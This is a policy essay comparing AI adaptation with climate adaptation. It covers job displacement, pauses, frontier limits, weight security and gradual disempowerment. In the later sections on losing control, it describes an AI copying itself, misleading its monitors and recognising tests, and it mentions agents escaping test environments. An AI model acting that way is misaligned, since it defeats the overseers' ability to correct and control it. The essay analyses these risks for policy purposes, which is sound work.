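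Germany moved much more slowly. It had about 600,000 hard-coal miners in 1957 and closed its last hard-coal mine in 2018. The government announced the end date in 2007, giving the remaining miners eleven years' notice, and many took early retirement. A 2020 law provides up to €40 billion by 2038 for the regions that still mine lignite, a softer coal. The lignite industry directly employed about 20,000 people, so this comes to up to €2 million per job, although much of the money is for railways and research institutes that will serve the whole region. At the same rate, support for 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs would cost €3 trillion.

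Retraining has a mixed record. The closest American model is Trade Adjustment Assistance, which helped people who had lost jobs to foreign competition. An official evaluation by D'Amico and Schochet (2012) found that participants earned less over the next four years than similar people outside the programme, partly because they spent time in training. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) compared workers whose applications happened to go to lenient officials with those whose applications went to strict ones, and found that workers who got help earned about $50,000 more over ten years, though the yearly advantage eventually disappeared.

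The evidence for wage insurance is more encouraging. The same programme paid some workers over 50 half the difference between their old and new pay for two years, up to $10,000 in total. Someone whose pay fell from $48,000 a year to $38,000 would receive $5,000 a year. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, found that eligible people returned to work sooner and earned more in the long run, and calculated that the scheme paid for itself. But Congress let the programme lapse in 2022, so building on it would first require new legislation.

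Neither wage insurance nor retraining fits the pattern of the past four years very well. Wage insurance compensates workers for a fall in pay, so it doesn't help a graduate who has never had a job. Retraining helps only if the new occupation still has jobs when the course ends. A miner who trained as an electrician could be fairly sure of that, but someone who begins a two-year accounting course today can't be. If experience protects workers from AI, the best training may be an entry-level job, but employers are cutting those. Governments could subsidise them directly, as they already do with apprenticeships.

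White-collar workers have some advantages over miners. They are less concentrated in one place, so a city that loses call-centre jobs usually has other employers. Young graduates can also move more easily than a 50-year-old miner who can't sell their house.

### Who is able to adapt

Averages hide large differences between people in the same occupation. Manning and Aguirre (2026), cited in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, looked at how well exposed workers could cope with losing their jobs, given their savings, age, transferable skills and local opportunities. Most of the highly exposed workers were fairly well placed, because many are well-paid professionals. But about 6.1 million Americans combined high exposure with little capacity to adapt. Many did clerical work, and about 86% were women. Helping this group would cost much less than a programme for everyone whose work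 involves a computer.

The differences between countries are larger. Climate change is unjust because the people who did least to cause it often suffer most from it. The least developed countries produced less than 0.4% of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, according to the IPCC. Yet death rates from floods, droughts and storms have been many times higher in the most vulnerable regions.

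The people who first borrowed the word "adaptation" for AI predicted the same injustice, expecting countries far from the developers to suffer most in the transition. One participant in those discussions added that the severity would depend on the pace. Societies might manage if AI went from doing 20% of tasks to doing all of them over 50 years, but no safety net could cope with the same change in three.

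So far the evidence supports only part of this prediction. In *Gen-AI: Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2024), staff at the International Monetary Fund estimated that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies but only 26% in low-income countries, where more people farm or sell goods in person. Subsistence farmers are directly exposed to drought but hardly exposed to AI. The richest countries face the most direct disruption from AI, which is the reverse of the pattern for climate change.

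Poor countries are much less prepared. Advanced economies average 0.68 on the International Monetary Fund's index of readiness for AI, which covers digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation, while low-income countries average 0.32. In 2024 about 93% of people in high-income countries used the internet, compared with 27% in low-income ones, according to the International Telecommunication Union. The International Labour Organization estimates that fewer than 10% of people in low-income countries receive any social protection benefit, such as a pension or unemployment pay. A government that has no payroll records for most of its workers can't offer them wage insurance, even with plenty of notice.

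These countries also have less protection against a biological attack, and a disease would reach them whether or not anyone there used AI. At the end of 2021, a year after the first covid-19 vaccinations, fewer than one person in ten in low-income countries had received a dose. Even a vaccine developed in 100 days would arrive far later in a country that has to wait for others to finish buying it.

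Low average exposure can also hide a few vulnerable industries. The Philippines employs about 1.8 million people in call centres and other office work for foreign companies, and AI may automate much of this work. If an American bank replaces its Manila call centre with AI, the savings go to the bank and its customers. The United States can tax some of the gain to support its own workers, but the Philippines loses both the wages and the tax on them. Rich countries have accepted a duty under the UN climate convention to help vulnerable ones pay for adaptation, though they provide only about a tenth of what is needed. No treaty places a similar duty on the countries that profit most from AI.

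## Relying on resilience or restricting AI to gain time

Cutting emissions lowers the temperature the world eventually reaches. The IPCC estimates that each thousand billion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds about 0.45°C of warming, whenever people emit it. If countries permanently leave in the ground coal that would have released a hundred billion tonnes, the world ends up roughly 0.045°C cooler. Burning that coal ten years later instead of now doesn't change the eventual temperature.

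Most restrictions on AI delay the spread of a capability without preventing it, much as burning coal later delays emissions without reducing the total. The cost of matching an existing model keeps falling, so the capability eventually becomes available to anyone. Permanent bans are the exception, but they last only as long as everyone who could build the banned system obeys them.

Putting off a harm can still prevent some of it. Suppose hospitals need 24 months to protect themselves against a new kind of attack, and open-weight models will make the attack easy in five months. That leaves 19 months without protection. If each of those months carries a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one is

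1 − 0.99^19 ≈ 17%.

Delaying the models by three months brings this down to about 15%. If the hospitals instead halve their response time to 12 months, it falls to about 7%. But if the hospitals do no work during the delay, the unprotected period starts later and lasts just as long. The dispute between resilience and restriction is therefore largely about how long restrictions can delay AI and how much faster institutions could respond.

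### The case for resilience first

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly, but they do not assume that misuse will be slow too. They point out in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before doing harm. They want governments to invest heavily in resilience and to avoid "extraordinary" restrictions on AI companies.

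They were replying to Thompson (2026), a journalist who accepts their view of the labour market but not of the risks. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, he thinks AI is not a normal technology, because AI models develop abilities that even their developers did not expect. In his view, this can justify rules that stop companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous.

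Thompson's argument is stronger when a danger arrives without warning. A city can't stock the right medicine for a threat nobody has thought of, but a rule that holds back every new frontier model for testing also covers unexpected abilities. The tests still have to find those abilities, and AISI reported one of GPT-6 Astra's most striking hacking abilities at least seven weeks after customers could first use the model.

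Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on predicted harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses the normal legislative process. They think each of these features calls for a stronger justification, but they do not rule such measures out. They consider export controls on chips modest, and they see some value in testing models before release if it gives defenders more time.

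Kapoor and Narayanan object to going further mainly because they think it would achieve little. They estimate that the public can get a capability within a few months of its appearance at the frontier, which is consistent with most of the measured lags. To hold it back for longer, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then perhaps paid access to closed ones, then the movement of researchers. They ask supporters of restriction to say in advance where they would stop.

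They also draw on two earlier attempts to control dangerous information. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to post bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped a criminal. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. Courts and later officials undid most of those restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption. Both cases are good reasons for caution about restricting software, though neither a bomb recipe nor an encryption program could help somebody start a pandemic.

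For hacking, they point out that software has for years been better than people at finding flaws. Programs called fuzzers, for example, feed a system huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks it. Anyone can download fuzzers, and they have mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems best. The precedent applies better to finding flaws than to exploiting them, because a person still has to turn a flaw found by a fuzzer into an attack, while GLM-5.3 built its Firefox attacks by itself.

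Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have underinvested in resilience, and they blame the American political system, in which many people can block a decision. Resilience requires Congress to fund it, agencies to work together, and thousands of schools and hospitals to change what they do, whereas a restriction can be a single executive order aimed at a few companies. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, makes a similar complaint in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

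This concession weakens Kapoor and Narayanan's case considerably, because they accept that resilience depends on a government that is bad at the kind of work it involves. The 17 years from the first American guidance on DNA screening to full enforcement support that judgment. But the concession also weakens the case for restriction, since there is less reason to restrict AI to gain an extra six months if the same government would waste them. Kapoor and Narayanan's case is strongest for measures that can start before any warning, such as better screening of DNA orders.

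### Keeping dangerous models from terrorists

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, make the best-known case for nonproliferation, the policy Toner argued against. They argue that no government, however hostile to its rivals, wants terrorists to have a tool for making pathogens or shutting down power grids, so rival states have a reason to cooperate on keeping such tools from terrorist groups and small pariah states, as they did with nuclear material. They do not expect the same cooperation between the great powers, where they rely instead on deterrence, with each state threatening to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI.

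The shared interest seems real. In October 2026 China proposed a ban on exporting technology that uses AI to generate malicious software, along with limits on tools that find flaws automatically, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters story. Yet Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download.

Protecting model weights probably gains the most time of the three measures Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. Every estimate of the lag holds only if latecomers have to build their own model, because the lag is zero if thieves copy the weights. If somebody had stolen Mythos Preview in April, Glasswing's partners would have lost their 143 days. Protecting weights is also easier to defend against Kapoor and Narayanan's objections, because the burden falls on the company that holds the weights and no customer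 loses access.

Tracking chips is less promising against small groups. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments monitor chip shipments, keep inventories and require chips that can report their location. But, as Toner argued, running a finished model takes very few chips. At half a byte per parameter, even a model with three trillion parameters needs only about 1.5 terabytes of memory, which one or two large AI servers can provide.

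Their third measure is to give companies a reason to build in safeguards that detect and refuse dangerous requests, which works best with closed models. Hendrycks and colleagues describe much of this as a set of "wicked problems", where each solution creates new difficulties and governments' work never ends. Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar point when they say that controls on AI would constantly erode. The two sides differ over whether the months gained are worth the effort, and the answer depends on the harm. A few months may matter little for email fraud but a great deal for a pathogen, if a vaccine or a stock of respirators is nearly ready.

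### Pauses and bans

Some people want to stop frontier AI development. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could lose its right to exist.

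Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of leading AI companies support the bill, though it is unlikely to pass in the present Congress. One of them, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely result of the current path. No hospital or power company can prepare for such an event, so for anyone who shares his view, a delay is useful only if it leads to a solution. This makes the ban the closest AI counterpart to leaving coal in the ground.

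A legal limit on AI capability is harder to enforce than a limit on coal, which inspectors can weigh. The bill's first definition could arguably cover models that people already use, which match experts at many tasks but fail at others. A developer might not know whether a planned model was illegal until after training it.

The pause is better designed than a fixed delay of, say, six months. It would end once a new federal agency was running and had rules and a process for reviewing models, so a slow response would lengthen the delay. But the agency could be ready long before the hospitals are, and a government that disliked AI could extend the pause indefinitely by never finishing the rules.

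A pause in one country could even shorten the notice defenders get. Suppose American developers stop in January, when Chinese open-weight models are six months behind, and Chinese developers continue at the same speed. By July the open models have caught up. After that, the first model with each new hacking ability is one anybody can download, and defenders no longer see the ability in a closed model first. In practice Chinese developers would probably slow down, since some distill American models. The bill also directs the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls. Without an agreement, though, a long American pause could erase the lead that makes staged access possible.

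In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants to slow AI development without stopping it. He says the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could have explained what to do with the extra time. The models of that time were too simple to teach researchers much about how dangerous AI would behave, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that today's models are good subjects, and that an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

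Amodei's plan begins with giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, a measure Anthropic has adopted. Companies in democratic countries would then adopt common limits, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult, and talks with authoritarian governments would follow. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. It proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

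Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition makes companies careless, but objects to letting him set the pace. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public, and the leading company loses least when everyone slows down. This is a good argument for an independent referee, but it doesn't show that slowing down would be a mistake.

President Trump took a different course at the end of September, when he gathered the heads of the technology companies to agree on an accord. Basu (2026) sums up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". According to Amodei, the accord does encourage companies to admit outside evaluators.

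Much of the disagreement about pauses depends on how fast AI is expected to improve. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* forecasts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, and will become so capable that present estimates of what it can't do will no longer apply. If that is right, lead times could shrink to weeks while a new law still takes years, and resilience would have to be in place beforehand. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, institutions have decades to adjust to the economic changes and can improve their defences as attacks occur. A pause is worth much more in the first case.

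### What short delays have bought

Staged access has produced the longest useful delay so far. It gave Glasswing's first partners about five months with Mythos Preview, but put defenders outside the programme at a disadvantage. Delay can also leave society preparing for abilities that are no longer the most advanced, because the developer can already be working on the next model while the public waits for this one.

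Developers of open-weight models have held back their weights for much shorter periods. Z.ai waited two weeks with GLM-5.3. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 4 November, twelve days later. Verizon's figures suggest how little anyone can install in that time. If organisations fix half of their known flaws in 55 days, then in twelve days they fix about

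1 − 2^(−12/55) ≈ 14%.

In 90 days they would fix about 68%. A twelve-day wait is a small burden, and it may be enough for a web service that can update itself overnight, but most hospitals would need closer to 90 days.

Moonshot also tried to make the model itself less dangerous by removing material on cyberattacks from the training text and from the environments where it practised tasks. It did not want to publish weights that would extend what open models can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores on Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

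| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3, which had come out by July. At the pace of those roughly three months, 9.5 points is two or three weeks of progress. The delay may be somewhat longer, since the last few tasks on a test are usually the hardest.

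Attackers can also choose another model. Because DeepSeek's model was available, Moonshot's restraint lowered the best score available to them from 90.5% to 85.7%, about half of the reduction in the score of Moonshot's own model. It will have no effect once somebody releases a model that scores above 90.5%. One company's restraint can gain much time only if the others follow it.

Removing training material has an advantage over teaching a model to refuse, because a user can't get a model to use knowledge it never acquired. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that when the British and American testing institutes examined Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts related to biological weapons from a small model's training. The gaps in its knowledge remained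 after 300 million tokens of further training on the missing subject, though an attacker with more data and computing power could still fill them.

Hacking ability is harder to remove than biology knowledge because it overlaps more with ordinary programming, which probably explains why the released model still solved 81% of the tasks. It scored 65.7% on a general coding test, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5, so it is still useful to programmers. The cuts may have hurt defenders more. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations check their own software, but a model that is worse at exploiting flaws is also worse at showing a company which of its flaws are serious. The model's size also slows some criminals. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) puts it in the three-trillion-parameter class, which is far too large for a home computer.

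### Limits on the frontier

A longer delay would need an agreement among the leading developers. Alaga and Schuett proposed an early design in *Coordinated pausing*. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses the relevant work, and the other developers pause too once they hear about it. They resume only after studying the danger and taking adequate precautions.

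Pachocki's "common limits" follow similar logic, but use pretraining loss as one of the measures. In December, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing the company's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. He wants a limit mainly to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. Lorica reported that Kaplan worries developers would find ways around a cap on pretraining alone. Lorica would also track how much of the work on new models AI does, and whether people are getting better at monitoring it.

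Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, examine the simplest version, in which companies train no model with a lower loss for at least a few months. Developers often express loss as perplexity. If a model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n tokens that actually appear in a text, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/n) × (ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)).

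Perplexity is 2 for a model that gives every correct token a probability of one half, but infinite for a model that gives even one correct token a probability of zero. Larsen and colleagues point out that a company could therefore build an extremely capable model that never writes the letter Z, and its very bad perplexity score would keep it within the limit. Auditors would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training code and try to bring out abilities that the company had hidden.

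Larsen and colleagues are more worried about what happens when the limit ends. Researchers would keep finding better methods without using them, and this unused progress, or overhang, could produce a sudden jump. Suppose a limit lasts twelve months, and the companies return to their old trend three months after it ends. They would have made fifteen months of progress in three. New threats that would have come every four months would come about every 24 days, just when defenders have lost the limit's protection.

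The recent speed-up makes this more serious. By Cotra and Denain's figures, a one-year cap would now hold back as much improvement as developers used to make in seven years. Better methods could also leak to a company outside the agreement.

Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit, because the time before the jump has value and governments could lift the limit gradually or keep it. They would prefer to limit research on training methods as well, so that less overhang builds up. They also doubt that limiting loss alone is enough, because current base models may already be good enough for later training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher.

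A cap on the frontier can help adaptation by spacing out future threats. If new ones arrived every eight months instead of every four, a country whose teams need ten months for each would need at least 1.25 teams to keep up, down from 2.5. But the cap can't lengthen the notice for a threat like GLM-5.3, because it doesn't stop open-weight developers from catching up with models that already exist.

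People might not use the time. Climate planners had decades and used them poorly, and in seven months open-source maintainers fixed only a small part of what Mythos Preview found. The proposals do tie the delay to work, but mostly to work by the developers themselves. Pachocki's limit would move once people could understand and monitor AI well enough. Amodei would spend the extra time chiefly on making models safe, though he also mentions public debate. Neither condition requires other organizations to adapt, such as hospitals updating their scanners. A government that wanted the time for adaptation could add its own conditions, such as requiring all DNA suppliers to screen their orders, and fund the work while the limit lasts.

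### Does adaptation weaken support for prevention?

Al Gore raised the worry about adaptation moral hazard in 1992, when he called the belief that people can adapt to almost anything "a kind of laziness, an arrogant faith in our ability to react in time" (quoted in *Notes from the other existential risk*). His objection was partly about response time, and the heat deaths of 2003 and 2021 suggest that this concern was justified. By 2008 he had changed his mind because poor countries needed help with changes already under way.

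The best-known attack on this attitude is *Lifting the taboo on adaptation*, which Pielke, Prins, Rayner and Sarewitz published in Nature in 2007. They argued that even rapid emission cuts would take decades to affect the climate, while people were becoming more vulnerable for other reasons, such as the growth of coastal cities. In Manila Bay, one of their examples, climate change was raising the sea by a few millimetres a year, but groundwater pumping was sinking the land by several centimetres a year or more. A policy that dealt only with emissions would have left most of the flood risk unaddressed.

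In an essay for Undark, the anthropologist Peter Sutoris raises a political version of Gore's worry. He argues that rich countries have used adaptation to put off changes that would disturb their economies, and that this was easy while the worst damage was in places like Bangladesh and the Marshall Islands. One reader called this a straw man because nobody proposes adaptation alone. Nobody does so openly, but a government can praise both policies and still use one as an excuse to neglect the other. Adaptation gets much less money than mitigation, but that is weak evidence against such neglect, because a government can delay a carbon tax without spending anything.

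Most studies of ordinary people have found little sign that learning about adaptation reduces support for mitigation. Howell, Capstick and Whitmarsh (2016) gave 800 people in Britain one of four short texts about either adaptation or emission cuts, by either individuals or the government. Overall, those who read about adaptation were no less favourable to cutting emissions. People with little concern about the climate seemed to find adaptation more engaging. Carrico and colleagues (2015) found no evidence of the effect in the United States, and Urban and colleagues (2021) reached the same conclusion in four countries. In New Zealand, Evans, Milfont and Lawrence (2014) found that people who thought about how their own area might adapt became more willing to cut emissions, possibly because the danger seemed more real to them.

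Most of these studies measure what people say just after reading something. Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016) measured what people spent. They told some participants in Germany about a proposal to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, then let all participants buy carbon offsets. Those who had been told about the proposal bought more offsets than the others.

Support for a policy can fall when people are offered a cheap alternative. In six experiments, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) asked people about a carbon tax, and let some of them also support a scheme that signs households up for green electricity unless they opt out. The second option reduced support for the tax, even in a group that included people involved in making policy. The effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little the scheme would achieve and emphasised that the tax need not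 cost much. The scheme was meant to cut emissions, so the experiments did not test adaptation. But considering a second policy is closer to a legislature's choice than reading a text is, and the results suggest that advocates of resilience should be frank about how much harm would remain.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a related complaint from critics, that talk of human extinction from AI distracts the public from harms it already causes, such as bias and misinformation. In three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, headlines about extinction made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms. People can evidently hold two worries about AI at once, as they can about the climate. The experiments did not test whether news of better defences makes voters less willing to restrict AI.

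Even a reassuring answer from voters would not cover the companies. A few developers would bear most of the cost of any restriction, and they also fund some of the work on resilience, so they have a stronger motive than the average voter to present resilience as a substitute for restriction. One safeguard is to make a company's permission to release a model depend on defences that outsiders have checked, so that the company gains nothing from pledging money for resilience until the protection exists.

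## Harms that adaptation may be unable to contain

Delaying an AI release until defences are ready works only if somebody can build them. For some climate harms nobody can, however much they spend. The IPCC's *Point of Departure and Key Concepts* calls a limit to adaptation hard if no measure would prevent an intolerable risk, and soft if such measures may exist but aren't currently available. A risk is intolerable if it threatens a basic norm, such as public safety, even after people have adapted.

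### Soft and hard limits

Smallholder farmers in parts of Africa, Asia, Europe and Latin America have already reached soft limits, according to the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers*. A farmer whose maize fails in a drought might save the next crop with a well, a pump and hardier seed. All of these exist, but she can't afford them and no bank will lend her the money. The limit is soft because a subsidy or a loan would let her adapt further.

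Some warm-water coral reefs have reached a hard limit to adaptation. When the sea stays about 1°C above its usual summer maximum for several weeks, corals expel the algae that feed them, and many then starve. Conservationists can reduce pollution and overfishing, which helps a reef recover from one hot summer, but only mitigation can limit how much the ocean warms. In 2018 the IPCC projected that 70 to 90% of these reefs would disappear at 1.5°C of warming and more than 99% at 2°C.

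Most of the AI harms with known remedies resemble the farmer's problem. Hospitals could replace old scanners, DNA suppliers could screen every order, and poor countries could build the records they need to pay unemployment benefits. They lack money, staff or a law. But a soft limit can act like a hard one for a while, because a remedy doesn't help people who were harmed before it arrived.

The clearest candidates for a hard limit to adaptation are harms that cause permanent damage and also destroy people's ability to respond. Permanent damage alone is not enough. The deaths in the 1970 cyclone could not be undone, but Bangladesh could still protect the survivors from the next storm. Survivors of an engineered pandemic could probably build better defences too, unless the disease killed so many people that nobody could organise the work.

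### Losing control of advanced AI

Toner leaves AI takeover out of her strategy for this sort of reason. She sees adaptation buffers as a variation on how people usually deal with a technology that gives criminals better tools. People have long experience with such technologies but no experience with machines smarter and more capable than themselves, so she is much less confident that adaptation would work against a takeover.

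Suppose a company gives an AI system wide access to its computers, and the system pursues a goal that its developers did not intend. If it can plan, hack and persuade better than the people trying to stop it, it may copy itself elsewhere and mislead whoever is monitoring it. Engineers could use what they learned from car crashes to make cars safer because they were still in charge afterward. After a successful AI takeover, nobody would be able to apply the lesson. AI agents left their test environments more than once in 2026, but people kept control and could investigate.

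An AI takeover would be a hard limit to adaptation only if AI could keep the power it seized. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. An AI system that seized a power grid for a week would do terrible damage, but engineers could retake the grid and redesign it.

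Bernardi and colleagues do list adaptations to loss of control, but for a slower process in which companies, governments and armies hand decisions to AI because it seems cheaper or better, without anyone meaning harm. As people find the AI's work harder to check, they use other AI systems to audit it. Eventually AI makes important decisions on a large scale, and no person can effectively oversee them.

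Their proposals follow the same three stages as those for fraud or terrorism. To avoid the problem, regulators could restrict automation in high-stakes roles until a system had proved trustworthy, just as they require new drugs to go through trials. To defend against it, lawmakers could require human review of some decisions, as a 2023 US Senate bill would have done for nuclear launches. Auditors could check other important decisions before anyone acted on them, while testers tried to fool the auditors. The law could also protect employees who report problems. As a remedy, an agency could remove a harmful AI system from a company's management, much as competition authorities break up monopolies.

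All of these measures work only if people remain in charge. An agency can remove an AI executive only if the company, the courts and the police still obey the agency. The measures could stop society from reaching the limit, but they could not bring society back once it had.

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor are more confident that ordinary institutions can keep people in charge. They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power to change the world. They accept that capability will probably keep growing, but think people can decide how much power to give AI systems. Researchers who fear superintelligence usually doubt this, and focus on ensuring that a very powerful system would have the right goals.

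Their methods come largely from existing engineering. Engineers can limit a system to the files it needs, make it stop automatically when a reading crosses a safety threshold, and allow it to take only actions that somebody can reverse. They trust human review less than Bernardi and colleagues do. They argue that a person who has to approve every decision will either start approving them without checking or lose business to a less careful competitor. Human review works much better for a rare decision, such as a nuclear launch, than for a bank's millions of card payments.

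Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to filter out dangerous systems before giving them much responsibility. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible tries to steal them, its owner will switch it off long before anyone lets it run a factory. The history of self-driving cars gives this some support. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit.

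Trying a system in small jobs before giving it more power fails as a filter if the system behaves well only until it has that power. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception an engineering problem, and point out that testers can examine a model's internal workings and use AI to help them. But recent models are getting better at recognising tests, which makes a good record in small jobs weaker evidence of how they would behave with more power.

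The disagreement depends on assumptions about speed and power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to take decades to hand over important work to AI, which leaves time for many small failures. People who fear a takeover think AI could improve so much within months or a few years that the tests would no longer be adequate. Narayanan and Kapoor also assume that people grant AI its power and can withhold it, while those who fear a takeover think a capable enough system could take power without permission.

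Evidence from 2026 counts against Narayanan and Kapoor on one narrow point, because models have become very good at breaking into computers. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in the Zero Energy test, though no human defenders opposed it. Keeping control of a stolen network for years while governments try to take it back is much harder, and no model has shown it can. Their analysis also excludes military AI, and armies have stronger reasons than most companies to hand power to AI quickly.

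### Losing influence gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues start with why economies, cultures and states serve people at all. People influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But institutions also have to look after people to some extent because they can't function without them. They think people underestimate how much this dependence matters because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

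Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and for over a century about 60% of that output has gone to wages. Companies therefore mostly make what people want, and people can mostly afford it. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies that keep human staff and oversight lose out to those that don't. Wages then shrink, and the economy produces less for households and more for whoever now has the money. Total output may still grow quickly, so the usual statistics wouldn't show the harm.

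Culture has depended on people to pass it on, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. This limited how harmful a successful ideology could be. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss most of what people read could keep such an ideology going even if it ruined its human followers.

States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools, and one that relies on police officers can't fire on a crowd if they refuse. Many countries that rely on oil money give their citizens little say, which suggests what happens when the need weakens. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from people's wages and spending. A general strike would soon bankrupt it. If a few AI companies later provide that 80%, the same strike threatens at most 20%, and AI may be able to do the strikers' work.

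The three changes reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, and so weaken the laws and attitudes that might have restrained them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could make the loss of influence irreversible, because people would lose the tools they need to correct it. In January 2025, they wrote that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it.

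If they are right, adjusting to AI can reduce the capacity to adapt. For instance, a government could respond to unemployment by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. That would prevent poverty, and it may be the best policy available. But people who used to support the state with their taxes would depend on it for food and rent, so they would be in a weak position if it stopped listening to them. The embankments in Bangladesh similarly protected the fields while the land behind them sank.

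Skills can also disappear, because companies and students have less reason to invest in an ability that they expect AI to take over. For example, a benefits office might cope well with a large number of AI-written claims by having AI assess them. Ten years later, it may have nobody who could assess a claim by hand or notice that the system had begun to refuse people wrongly.

Disempowerment could begin before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for disempowerment in real chatbot conversations, suggests that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects the assistant's values more than those of the human members, important decisions will start to drift from what people value while people still formally make them. But deferring to an assistant, like following a doctor's advice,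 is not always a problem.

### Whether anyone would resist

Tom Davidson replies in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the argument shows how most people could lose power, but not how everyone could. If AI does all the work, the income goes to the people who own the AI and other capital. They can have AI invest for them, and governments can tax the rest. Owners and politicians would also want to know if they were about to lose control, and a truthful AI could warn them. Since only a few countries and companies lead in AI, he thinks their leaders could agree to stop. He guesses that, unless AI is misaligned (working against what its developers or users want), all humans losing power is about ten times less likely than power becoming extremely concentrated in the hands of a few people.

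That is a good objection to the claim that all humanity would lose control, but people outside the small group could still face just as hard a limit. Capital is also less secure than it looks, because its owners depend on a state to enforce their property rights. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on investments can't replace them if the state takes them.

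Davidson also asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they appear, since a gradual change gives them time to understand it and they could use AI to help. This seems right for many of the changes. A city that regrets automating its planning office, for example, can hire planners again. But Narayanan and Kapoor's own example of social media suggests that regulators respond slowly when a harm is hard to identify. They dealt with unsafe self-driving cars fairly quickly because a crash is easy to trace to its cause, but they were slow with social media because researchers still dispute what harm it does. A gradual loss of influence may be similarly hard to address, because it involves no single event, like a crash, that regulators could investigate.

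Davidson adds that handing decisions to AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent. If AI reliably did what people would want on reflection, refusing its help could be a grave mistake. This disagreement is about values as well as facts. Some people would find it intolerable to have no say in how they are governed, even by a kind and competent system, while others would hardly mind. The IPCC's definition allows for this disagreement, because whether a risk is intolerable depends on what a society values.

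In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that makes matters worse, and so describe a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Real societies argue about new technologies, organise against them and sometimes reverse course. He expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause major conflict before the technology arrives.

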